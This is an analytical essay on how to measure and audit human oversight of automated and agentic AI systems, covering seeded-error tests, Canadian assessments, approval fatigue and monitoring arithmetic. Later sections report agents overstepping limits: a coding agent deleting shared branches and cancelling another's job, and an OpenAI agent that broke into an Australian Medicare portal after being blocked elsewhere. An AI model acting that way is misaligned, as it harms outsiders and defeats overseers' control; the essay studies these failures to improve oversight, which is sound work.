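The hiring example shows clearly who does what, but it doesn't measure how well they do it. Gaube and colleagues note that errors may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time, but they don't limit the number of applicants per manager or specify how many transcription errors should trigger a warning. The warning tool would have to estimate the number of errors, because nobody has a correct transcript to compare with. The template has a place for measurable results of oversight, such as lower error rates, but the example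 leaves it out, and the instructions let users omit points that aren't relevant to them.

The air traffic control example is stronger on measurement. Its measures are safety incidents and their severity, late arrivals, and software errors that did not lead to an incident. Aviation already collects such figures, but a hiring department would have to start collecting them.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last, and an organisation would need a different test for each:

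- **Handover:** people take over when the system fails. The benefits office could switch the software off for a morning and see whether the caseworkers cope.
- **Error detection:** people notice wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The office could measure the detection rate.
- **Synergy:** people and the system together do better than either alone. The office would have to compare the caseworkers' final decisions with the software's own and with decisions that caseworkers make unaided.

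A form that only includes a question on whether oversight is "effective" leaves the organisation free to choose the easiest of these.

### Planting known errors

A detection rate is hard to measure from ordinary work because nobody knows which outputs are wrong. If 2% of the office's 200 daily refusals are wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of those, they miss fewer than two a day. An auditor who sampled 10% of the decisions would come across a missed error about once every six working days.

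Seeding errors is a faster way to measure oversight. The office takes closed cases whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and places them in the caseworkers' queue. It must stop any resulting letters from going out. The EDPS recommends seeding errors only where this does not harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

Suppose the office plants 20 wrong refusals and the caseworkers catch 12, an estimated detection rate of 60%. With only 20 cases, chance could shift this estimate considerably. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method for small samples, runs from about 39% to 78%, so the caseworkers could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths of wrong refusals.

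A larger test narrows the range. The table assumes that caseworkers always catch 60% and spend 13.5 minutes on each file.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Caseworker time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 4.5 hours |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 11 hours |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 22.5 hours |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 90 hours |

For other targets, an approximate formula gives the number of seeded errors *n* needed for a margin of *m* on either side of a detection rate *d*:

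*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) ÷ *m*²

If the detection rate *d* is 60%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 92 errors. Halving that margin to five points takes four times as many, about 369. A pass mark also needs to allow for this uncertainty, because a team that catches 18 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate as low as 70%.

With 100 seeded errors, the office would have a usable figure for the whole team after about half a day of its six caseworkers' time. Each caseworker would see only about 17 of the errors, too few for a usable individual figure. If one caught 14 of 20 and another caught 10 of 20, chance could easily explain the gap, so the office should not rank or discipline people on such numbers.

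The office also has to choose which errors to plant. If caseworkers caught 82% of garbled digits but only 31% of errors in applying the rules, as Beck and colleagues' participants did, a test with ten errors of each kind would give a detection rate of about 57%. A test with 18 garbled digits and two rule errors would give 77%, even though the caseworkers would be no better at catching either kind. A form that reports a detection rate should therefore also describe the planted errors.

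Seeding errors doesn't measure how often caseworkers reject correct recommendations, which the office also needs to know to tell whether review removes more errors than it adds. Measuring this rate takes less work. With the error rates used so far and a wrongful override rate of 3%, the caseworkers would override about eight recommendations a day, and a second team could re-decide all eight in under two hours.

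#### When reviewers know about the test

If the office announces a test for the second week of March, caseworkers will probably read more carefully that week and return to their old pace afterwards. They may also look for planted files and reject good recommendations that seem slightly odd. Some may recognise a planted file from an old date or a familiar name. In each case the office would measure how well caseworkers can review files, which may be much better than how well they usually review them.

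Secrecy also has drawbacks. Caseworkers who discover a hidden test may conclude that the office is trying to catch them out, and fear of blame already makes some reviewers less willing to disagree with software. A reasonable compromise is to tell caseworkers that planted files appear all year, but not which ones. Expecting them may itself help, since the EDPS lists injected anomalies as an aid to vigilance.

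How often the office plants errors also matters. At five a day, it would reach 100 in a month, but caseworkers would see more planted errors than genuine ones, which number about four a day. People may find errors more easily when errors are common, so the test could overstate how many the caseworkers normally catch. At two a week, the planted errors would barely change how common errors are, but the test would take a year, and the supplier might update the software before it ended.

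The office can check for these distortions by comparing how often caseworkers catch seeded errors and genuine ones. If they catch 80% of the seeded errors, but a second team finds that they caught only half of the genuine ones, the seeded errors are too easy to catch or too recognisable as plants.

### Who checks a completed form

A detection rate on a form is only as reliable as the people who produced it. The table compares three arrangements for checking.

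| Arrangement | Who checks | When | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS checklist | The organisation itself | When it chooses | Whatever the organisation decides to publish |
| Canada's peer review | Experts whom the department selects | Before launch, at Levels II to IV | The assessment, and the review or a summary of it |
| FRIA notification | The market surveillance authority, if it examines the form | After the deployer completes the assessment | Article 27 does not require publication |

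The advantage of self-assessment is that the benefits office knows its own caseloads, and a manager who wants to find problems can do so without waiting for an inspector. But the same manager may have promised that the software would save money. Notifying an authority brings in an outsider with legal powers, but the authority may not check the form it receives, and the deployer can start without its approval.

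Of the three, only Canada's peer review requires someone outside the project to read the answers before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department needs at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. The reviewers compare the AIA answers with the supporting documents and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that requires a new AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. This could catch a wrong answer that placed a system below the level at which a human must make the decision.

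The reviewers' independence has limits. The department chooses them and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest to disclose and manage. The guide also warns that two departments that review each other's systems may look biased. The final report goes to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary, but the guide only encourages it to publish its response.

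The guide's eleven areas of review include data quality, privacy, security and model development, but not human oversight. Reviewers should still come across it, because the suggested documents cover employee training and the points where humans intervene, and the Government of Canada expects reviewers to look for gaps in compliance with the whole directive. But a reviewer who specialises in data science could easily spend the one to three months of the review on the model.

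A more basic problem is that the review takes place before launch, when the reviewer can read that six caseworkers will share 200 refusals a day but cannot watch them do it. If four of the six have moved to other work a year later, the published review will still describe the original plan.

### What published Canadian assessments record

Publication lets anyone read the answers, and some of them are poor. On its form for the Employment Insurance model, Employment and Social Development Canada answered six different questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. Two of the questions were why the effects of a decision would be reversible and brief, and why the effects on people's rights would be small, but the paragraph addresses neither.

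The department also reported on the form that it had a process for logging overrides, but it answered "no" when asked whether it had a mechanism to capture feedback from the system's users. An officer who noticed that the model kept misreading one kind of employment record could correct the file but had no formal way to report the pattern. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the real-time layer of oversight had no formal link to the systemic layer. Because the system was Level I, no peer reviewer had to check these answers.

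Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a more protective design for visitors who apply to extend their stay. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the tool approves eligibility in routine cases and sends the rest to officers. It never refuses an application or recommends a refusal, and an officer always does the security checks and makes the final decision. This rules out wrong automated refusals, though an officer might still think less of an application because the tool did not find it routine. For the peer review, the Government of Canada published an executive summary by Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, which is outside IRCC but still part of the government.

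The Government of Canada acknowledges that the peer review of another IRCC system, which sorts visa applications from abroad, "does not cover all considerations related to the Directive". A reader who sees only that a review took place could assume it covered everything, including the officers' role.

The border agency's ReportIn app uses facial recognition and location data to check the identity and whereabouts of people who report to the agency. The Government of Canada's summary of the assessment says that trained staff "will review every report made by an individual" and that this ensures human judgement. This commitment to human review is clear, but it would be much more useful if the summary also gave the number of reports each employee handles and the share of false matches staff catch.

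These systems use people in very different ways. In one, officers handle everything that is not routine. In another, staff look at every report, and in a third, agents check a random selection of claims. All three arrangements could work, but the published statements about them include no detection rates.

### Whether anyone audits compliance

Nobody appears to have published an audit that compares Canadian departments' answers on oversight with what their reviewers do. The evidence on narrower questions is not reassuring.

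In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness said the only assessment he knew of for ArriveCAN, the Canadian government's app for travellers entering the country, appeared a year and a half after the app's launch. An assessment that appears after launch cannot have shaped the original design. He added that the government had updated the app many times without a new assessment, and that one update caused a fault. This is one person's account, but the dates are easy to check.

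Departments have also published few assessments. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, listed seven from that department by December 2023. Western News (2024), a university news site, counted 18 across the whole government the following April. The federal AI register of November 2025 lists 409 systems, but it includes early projects and internal tools that make no decisions about the public, so the gap does not show that departments skipped hundreds of assessments. To find any missing assessments, someone would have to determine which systems in the register the directive covers.

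Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in the register. They found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, and that the register describes the technology while obscuring the discretion and training of the people who operate it. They warn that such registers can turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". They studied only the register's descriptions of the systems, so some departments may have better oversight than they report, but the public has no way to tell which ones.

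An independent body with access to internal records can go further. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examined how the border agency uses airline data to select passengers for closer attention. It found that this use complied with the Customs Act, but that the agency did not document its selections well enough for anyone to verify compliance with other rules. Although the review was not an audit of an AIA, it suggests that an auditor with full legal powers could still learn little from the benefits office if the office had never recorded why caseworkers agreed or disagreed with the software.

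Mandatory publication does not guarantee useful documents either. Australian government agencies must publish statements on their use of AI. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reports that many of these statements are hard to find and that some provide too little detail to comply with the requirements.

Canada may have strengthened its reporting requirements while weakening its threat of sanctions. Under the Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal, departments would have to summarize how each system meets the directive and send the summary to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of what departments report. The adopted text probably kept the pre-launch requirement. But the proposal also dropped the directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance. General Treasury Board rules may still allow penalties, though the directive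 itself would no longer mention them.

### Whether a weak form is worse than none

If nobody checks the answers, a form might do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green makes the same argument about human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful.

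Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. A government can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official then takes the blame for errors that the software made likely. Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it.

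The first step is too strong as a general rule, because call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores when a fault had made the scores wrong. But Green only needs to show that oversight fails often enough that nobody should assume it works. The second step depends on what would have happened without the oversight requirement. If the benefits office would have bought the software anyway, even a caseworker who catches one wrong refusal in five helps some applicants, as long as the caseworker doesn't overturn too many correct decisions. But if the promise of a caseworker persuaded the minister to approve software that is wrong 20% of the time, the promise left applicants worse off.

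Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) draws on the study of organisations to raise a related worry. Selbst notes that only the people who build a system know enough to assess it, so regulators have to leave them discretion and rely on their good faith. Companies then use that discretion to serve their own priorities, such as profit and avoiding liability, and an assessment meant to change the design can become paperwork. A company lawyer would rather sign "trained staff oversee the system" than "our reviewers missed eight of 20 planted errors", because a claimant could quote the second sentence in court.

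If honest figures expose organisations to lawsuits and vague ones do not, organisations will mostly give vague answers when a template makes measurements optional. A regulator could require the figures from everyone, or protect organisations that report a poor result and fix it.

Selbst still thinks assessments are worth having. They aim to make organisations consider harm early and to create documents policymakers can learn from. Selbst expects the first aim to be difficult in the short term, but the second can succeed without full compliance. Even a poor form records what the organisation claimed on a particular date. In its form, for example, Employment and Social Development Canada committed to a model that identifies no-change claims with 90% accuracy. If that means nine out of ten claims in the no-change group belong there, a spot check of 100 claims from that group should find about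 ten mistakes. A journalist or a member of parliament can now ask how many mistakes the agents found.

A form can also name a responsible person. The assistant deputy minister named on Canada's questionnaire cannot easily claim later to have known nothing about the system. This works only if the organisation fills in the field properly. On IRCC's form for a system that sorts work permit applications, the respondent's name is "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title is "N/A".

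Someone also needs a reason to act on the record. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) argue that the most important question about these assessments is how organisations respond to the evidence. A benefits office that learns its caseworkers catch 60% of planted errors could reduce their caseload, send the software back to the supplier, or file the result and change nothing. A template could require the office to state, before the test, the detection rate below which it would suspend the system.

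## What happens when agents act faster than people can review

The checks described so far suit software that produces one recommendation at a time. The caseworker sees the recommended refusal, decides, and moves on to the next file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. With an agent, one instruction can instead lead to hundreds of actions, and the result of each affects what the agent does next.

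Suppose the benefits office gave an agent the job of clearing incomplete applications. For one applicant, the agent might read the tax record, email a former employer to confirm employment dates, mark the application incomplete when no reply came by the deadline, close the file and send the letter. A caseworker would probably allow any one of these steps on its own. Together, they would deny the applicant a benefit because a former employer was on holiday and didn't reply in time. The employer would also learn from the email that the applicant is claiming benefits, and the office couldn't undo that even if it reopened the file the next day.

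*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates a model's output, an agent's decision and the action that follows. It also distinguishes access control, which covers the data a system may reach, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Most templates cover data and outputs at length but hardly address actions. The office might approve the agent's access to tax records on one page of a form and its use of email on another, without considering that the agent can now email someone's tax record to a stranger.

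Real agents have overstepped in similar ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal log of incidents with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code), and it tried to delete the shared copies, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases the agent was working on its assigned task, so a check that it was "used as intended" would have found nothing wrong.

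### Template questions that lose their meaning

Most templates are written for one output, one decision and one reviewer. The table shows what happens to some of their usual questions when the office uses an agent.

| Question | Software that recommends refusals | An agent that handles applications |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The caseworker who approves the letter | Perhaps a caseworker who approves the last step, after earlier steps have largely settled the result |
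| Can a person override the output? | Yes, until the letter goes out | Only if someone notices the step in time, and later steps may already depend on it |
| Are the effects reversible? | One answer covers every refusal | The answer differs from one action to the next |
| How often will the office use the system? | About 200 refusals a day | One task may contain hundreds of actions |
| How often do reviewers override it? | Changed recommendations divided by all recommendations | The rate depends on whether the office counts actions, plans or finished tasks |

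A recent experiment shows that the first question may reveal little. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Each participant had to make four analytical decisions along the way. For each decision, and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants did not know this.

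On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even when they had already taken a side, the agent's preference strongly affected whether they switched. On the final recommendation, the agent's preference made only a 17-percentage-point difference, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

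So the analysts may have made the final decision fairly independently, after the agent had steered most of the choices that led to it. An assessor would not have learned this from their written reasons, and would have found only a named expert, a decision and a plausible explanation. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

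Both options in this experiment were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment measures influence rather than accuracy. But Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume the expert still makes the decisions that matter. A template with questions about only the last decision relies on the same assumption.

A task can have irreversible effects even when nearly all of the agent's actions are reversible. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action had that same chance of being irreversible, a task of 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. An office that answered "the effects are reversible" because nearly all of its agent's actions are would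 then be wrong about most tasks of that length. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so some agents would take none and others many.

### How many reviewers an agent needs

An office could try to keep a human in the loop by having someone approve every action. The number of people this takes follows from simple arithmetic:

reviewers needed = (actions per hour × seconds per review) ÷ (3,600 × share of time spent reviewing)

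The numerator is the number of seconds of review work the agent creates per hour. The denominator is the number of seconds per hour one person can spend reviewing it, which is less than 3,600 because nobody reviews continuously.

If an agent performs 600 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, it creates 18,000 seconds of review work an hour. A reviewer who spends 80% of their time on review can do 2,880 seconds of that work, so one agent needs 6.25 reviewers and fifty agents need about 312. If the agents ran day and night, an office would need three shifts of that size. These inputs are illustrative, and each office would have to measure its own.

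Few organisations would hire 312 people to watch software they bought to save labour. Shortening the reviews is much cheaper, as the next table shows for the same agents.

| Seconds per review | Reviewers for one agent | Reviewers for fifty agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.25 | 312 |
| 18 | 3.75 | 188 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 10 |

All four rows describe an office where "a person approves every action". A reviewer with one second per action could do little more than click to approve it.

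The office could instead keep the 30-second reviews and make the agent wait for approval. One reviewer can get through 96 actions an hour, so the agent would run at 16% of its speed. That may be acceptable for a few sensitive jobs. For the rest, a manager with a backlog will be tempted to remove the approval step.

With enough agents, people cannot review every action. Suppose a laboratory set 1,000 agents to search DNA databases for 24 hours. At 600 actions an hour each, they would take 14.4 million actions, and the laboratory would need 6,250 reviewers working the whole time. But nobody would need to approve each search, because a search changes nothing and a scientist can check the findings afterwards. Checking afterwards would not be enough if the same agents were sending letters to benefit claimants, because a letter can affect a claimant before anyone reviews it.

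In Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even if the employees had done nothing but supervise, they could have given each hour of agent work only ten minutes of attention, or one second per action if an agent took 600 actions an hour.

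Wilmers and colleagues also found that reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week. That estimate excludes time spent checking the output or looking at the steps behind it. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the agents as a group. Anthropic uses AI far more than most employers do, so its ratio is better read as an early sign than as a typical figure.

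### Whether a person can stop the agent in time

If nobody approves each action, the office can put a person on the loop instead. This avoids most of the workload but adds a condition about time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm occurs

Suppose the agent starts sending refusal letters to the wrong people, one every six seconds. The overseer needs 20 seconds to notice, 30 seconds to decide that this is a fault, and 10 seconds to stop the agent. (These figures are illustrative too.) By then, ten letters have gone out. Whether that counts as success depends on the harm. It probably does if the office can phone the ten people and apologise. But if the agent is emailing medical records, the first message causes the harm, and the overseer could have prevented it only by seeing in an earlier step that it was coming.

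In Baum and Laux's terms, a gate always meets the timing condition, because the action waits for the reviewer, but it creates the workload calculated above. A switch reduces the workload but meets the condition only if the overseer is fast enough. Adding staff can help overseers notice problems, since each person watches fewer agents. It doesn't help them decide much faster, because someone still has to work out what the agent is doing and why, and two people may take longer to decide than one.

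The EDPS checklist comes close to covering this with its item on average reaction time. But an average can hide slow responses, during which an agent can take many actions. An overseer who responds in 30 seconds nine times out of ten and in five and a half minutes the tenth time has an average of one minute. At 600 actions an hour, the agent would take 55 actions before the slow response. The form would need to include slow response times as well as the average, and an estimate of how soon the agent could do serious harm, so that reviewers can judge whether the overseer responds fast enough.

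### How people supervise agents in practice

The best published data on approvals come from Claude Code. For a long time, its default setting required users to approve actions such as running commands. Anthropic says this led to approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approval fatigue is closely related to automation bias, but the number of requests is an added cause.

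The table uses figures from three Anthropic publications, the latest being *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 93% in an earlier count, 97% by August 2026 |
| Plans that users reject when the agent presents one | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission requests switched off | 25% |
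| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% among newer users, over 40% among those with 750 sessions |
| Turns in which users interrupt the agent | 5% among new users, about 9% among experienced ones |

An approval rate of 97% proves little by itself, for the same reason that a low override rate proves little. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires planting some among the requests.

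Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general study of coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

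This is a seeded-error test like the one proposed for the benefits office, and the detection rate is far below the 60% assumed there. The rate could be higher among people doing their own jobs, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, had no project of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in manual review looking weak. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

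Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts the main point. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the automatic check would still have let through 11% of the commands.

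Users seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. A plan covers a whole task, so a person reads one document instead of dozens of separate requests and can see how the steps fit together. But users may also reject a plan because it is slow or because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how often they caught danger. Testing users on plans with planted faults would make the comparison fair, but nobody has published such a test.

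#### Whether interruptions show active oversight

Experienced users more often let agents act without asking for approval, and they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

The reasons for the interruptions make this less convincing as evidence of oversight. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Most of these reasons concern getting the job finished, and a user who often interrupts for them can still miss an action that deletes someone else's data. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which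 would need more correction however carefully they watched.

Human involvement also seems to decline where mistakes would be harder to spot. For agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex tasks. A Claude model classified the actions, and staff found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real shares are probably lower. But it may also have missed later human review that was outside the data Anthropic could see.

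Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic and the testers' results both support it for long runs of routine actions. They don't support dropping approval altogether. An agent that asks for permission twice a day, each time for something irreversible, would cause much less fatigue, and Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

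#### When the form describes a setting that users have changed

On Microsoft's impact assessment form, a team can tick the option for a system that waits for a person's approval before acting. For an agent, that may describe only its default setting. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Almost half had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything.

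If the benefits office's staff did the same, the assessment would still describe a person approving every action, even though each caseworker had privately decided not to do so. No one would have changed the software or broken a written procedure. To discover this, the office would have to count how many actions people actually approved.

The supplier can also change how much human oversight an agent gets. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans started with the automatic check instead of manual approval, unless the customer had chosen another default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An office on one of those plans that had relied on the old default would have had to revise its assessment in August, even if it had not changed any settings.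 Canada's rule that departments update an assessment when a system's functions change would arguably cover this, but someone in the department would have to read the supplier's announcement to know that an update was due.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a partly public portal for statistics on the scheme's use.

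Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent was researching medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the safeguards that OpenAI usually builds into its public models.

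The table gives the dates in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
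| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for reporting security problems. It arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody noticed it until a routine check of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later.

The damage appears to have been limited. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. The government also found that the agent had accessed non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were no "broader compromises"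 of the government's network but called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It apologised for the access and for how it had responded.

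#### What oversight there was

As far as is known, OpenAI's staff found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. In Baum and Laux's terms, this was asynchronous oversight, so it came too late to stop the agent. It isn't clear whether anyone was supposed to be watching this run as it happened, but if someone was, they did not stop it.

The timing condition failed by a wide margin, because the agent needed at most an hour or so and the company took up to 54 days to notice. A faster decision or a better stop button would not have helped, since both are useful only after someone has noticed. The review did eventually find this run, which is to the company's credit given how many it had to go through. But the company then took another 29 days to tell the agency, and during that time the portal may have remained open to anyone else who discovered the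 same weakness.

Approving each action might not have helped either, even if OpenAI had found enough reviewers. A reviewer who sees that an agent researching medical spending wants to open a Medicare statistics page has good reason to approve it. The request would look suspicious only to someone who knew that another health agency's site had just blocked the agent from getting the data it was looking for. Reviewers would have had to follow the sequence of actions, and few could do that with 30 seconds per action.

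#### The question that would have exposed the gap

"Is there human oversight?" would not have revealed the problem, because OpenAI could have pointed to its reviews. Nor would a question about who makes the final decision, since nobody was deciding anything about a person. Of the items in the templates examined here, the EDPS's reaction time comes closest. For an agent, it could read:

> If the agent left its task and entered a system it had no permission to use, how long would it take you to notice, and how long to stop it?

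For this run, the true answer to the first half of the question was up to 54 days. Before June, OpenAI's staff could only have estimated it, and they might have written "within hours" in good faith. The question would therefore have to ask for a time measured in a drill, just as a detection rate has to come from a test.

A second question is how people outside the organisation learn that its agent has harmed them. The sixth element of the FRIA includes complaints, but Services Australia was not a customer, a deployer or an affected applicant. It had no reason to expect an agent from OpenAI, let alone to complain about one. A useful form would require the organisation to state whom it will tell if its agent harms an outsider, through which channel and how soon. A manager reviewing the form would probably have rejected a plan to write to the public inbox after 29 days.

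Neither question would have helped unless someone had to answer it, and most of the templates would not have applied to this agent. They cover systems that an organisation is about to put into use, and the agent was still in training and evaluation. That limit made sense when a system under test could affect only the people testing it. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders before anyone has decided to deploy it, so its developer would need to complete the assessment before the first test that gives it such access.

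## Advance limits, sampling, automatic monitoring and stop controls

When an agent takes hundreds of actions an hour, people can oversee it without approving each one. They can set limits before it starts, approve only its most consequential actions, have software flag suspicious ones for them to review, or check the logs afterwards and undo mistakes. The table shows how these methods apply to the benefits office's agent.

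| Arrangement | What a person decides | When | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Which records the agent can open, whom it can write to and how many letters it can send | Before the agent starts | The agent does harm without exceeding any limit |
| Approval of consequential actions | Whether a particular refusal goes out | Just before the action | Someone has classed a harmful action as routine |
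| Automatic monitoring | Whether a flagged action is harmful | When the software flags it | The software misses the action, or the reviewer lets it through |
| Sampling of logs | Whether past actions were right, and whether to stop the agent and reverse them | Hours or weeks later | The sample misses the mistake, or nobody can undo it |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on all four and includes examples from companies that use agents.

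### Limits set in advance

A limit enforced by software works without anyone watching. If the office only instructs the agent not to email outsiders, the agent might misread the instruction or lose track of it. IMDA therefore prefers controls that make a forbidden action impossible, such as an email account that can only reach colleagues. It also recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task.

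Payroll suits this arrangement well. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent can access, the rules for expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them.

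The ceiling would catch a payroll that is far too large, but not a mistake that keeps the total below it. Suppose base salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, so the ceiling is $525,000. The agent could overpay one employee by $20,000, or swap two people's salaries, without reaching it. Terminal 3 has other checks, including one on account details, but whoever sets the limits still has to guess beforehand what could go wrong. They may also set the limits loosely so that the agent doesn't keep stopping.

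### Approval of consequential actions

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments and sent messages, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its job. The reviewer gets far fewer requests this way and can spend longer on each. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its own sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 600 actions an hour would need approval for about five irreversible ones, which would take the reviewer about 15 minutes at three minutes each.

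This works only if someone has sorted the actions correctly. When the benefits agent marks an application incomplete, staff can easily reverse the change, so the office might class it as routine even though it largely determines the refusal.

How long an approval lasts also matters. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, can read files without approval. By default, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command. A command approved in January may therefore still be approved in June, when the project might contain live customer data. Tencent reduces this risk by having the software request new approval when a later command looks suspicious.

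### Automatic monitoring that escalates suspicious actions

Suppose monitoring software checks all 600 of an agent's hourly actions and sends 2% of them to a person, who spends 30 seconds on each:

600 × 0.02 = 12 actions

12 × 30 seconds = 6 minutes

Each agent therefore needs six minutes of review per hour. By the workload formula in the previous section, fifty agents would need about six reviewers, compared with 312 if people reviewed everything.

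How much harm this prevents depends on both the filter and the reviewer. If the filter flags 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer catches 60% of those, together they stop:

0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54%

Out of 100 harmful actions, the filter would miss 10 and the reviewer would wrongly approve 36. Improving the filter would not help much, as the table shows.

| Harmful actions the filter flags | Flagged harmful actions the reviewer catches | Harmful actions stopped |
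|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 54% |
| 99% | 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% |
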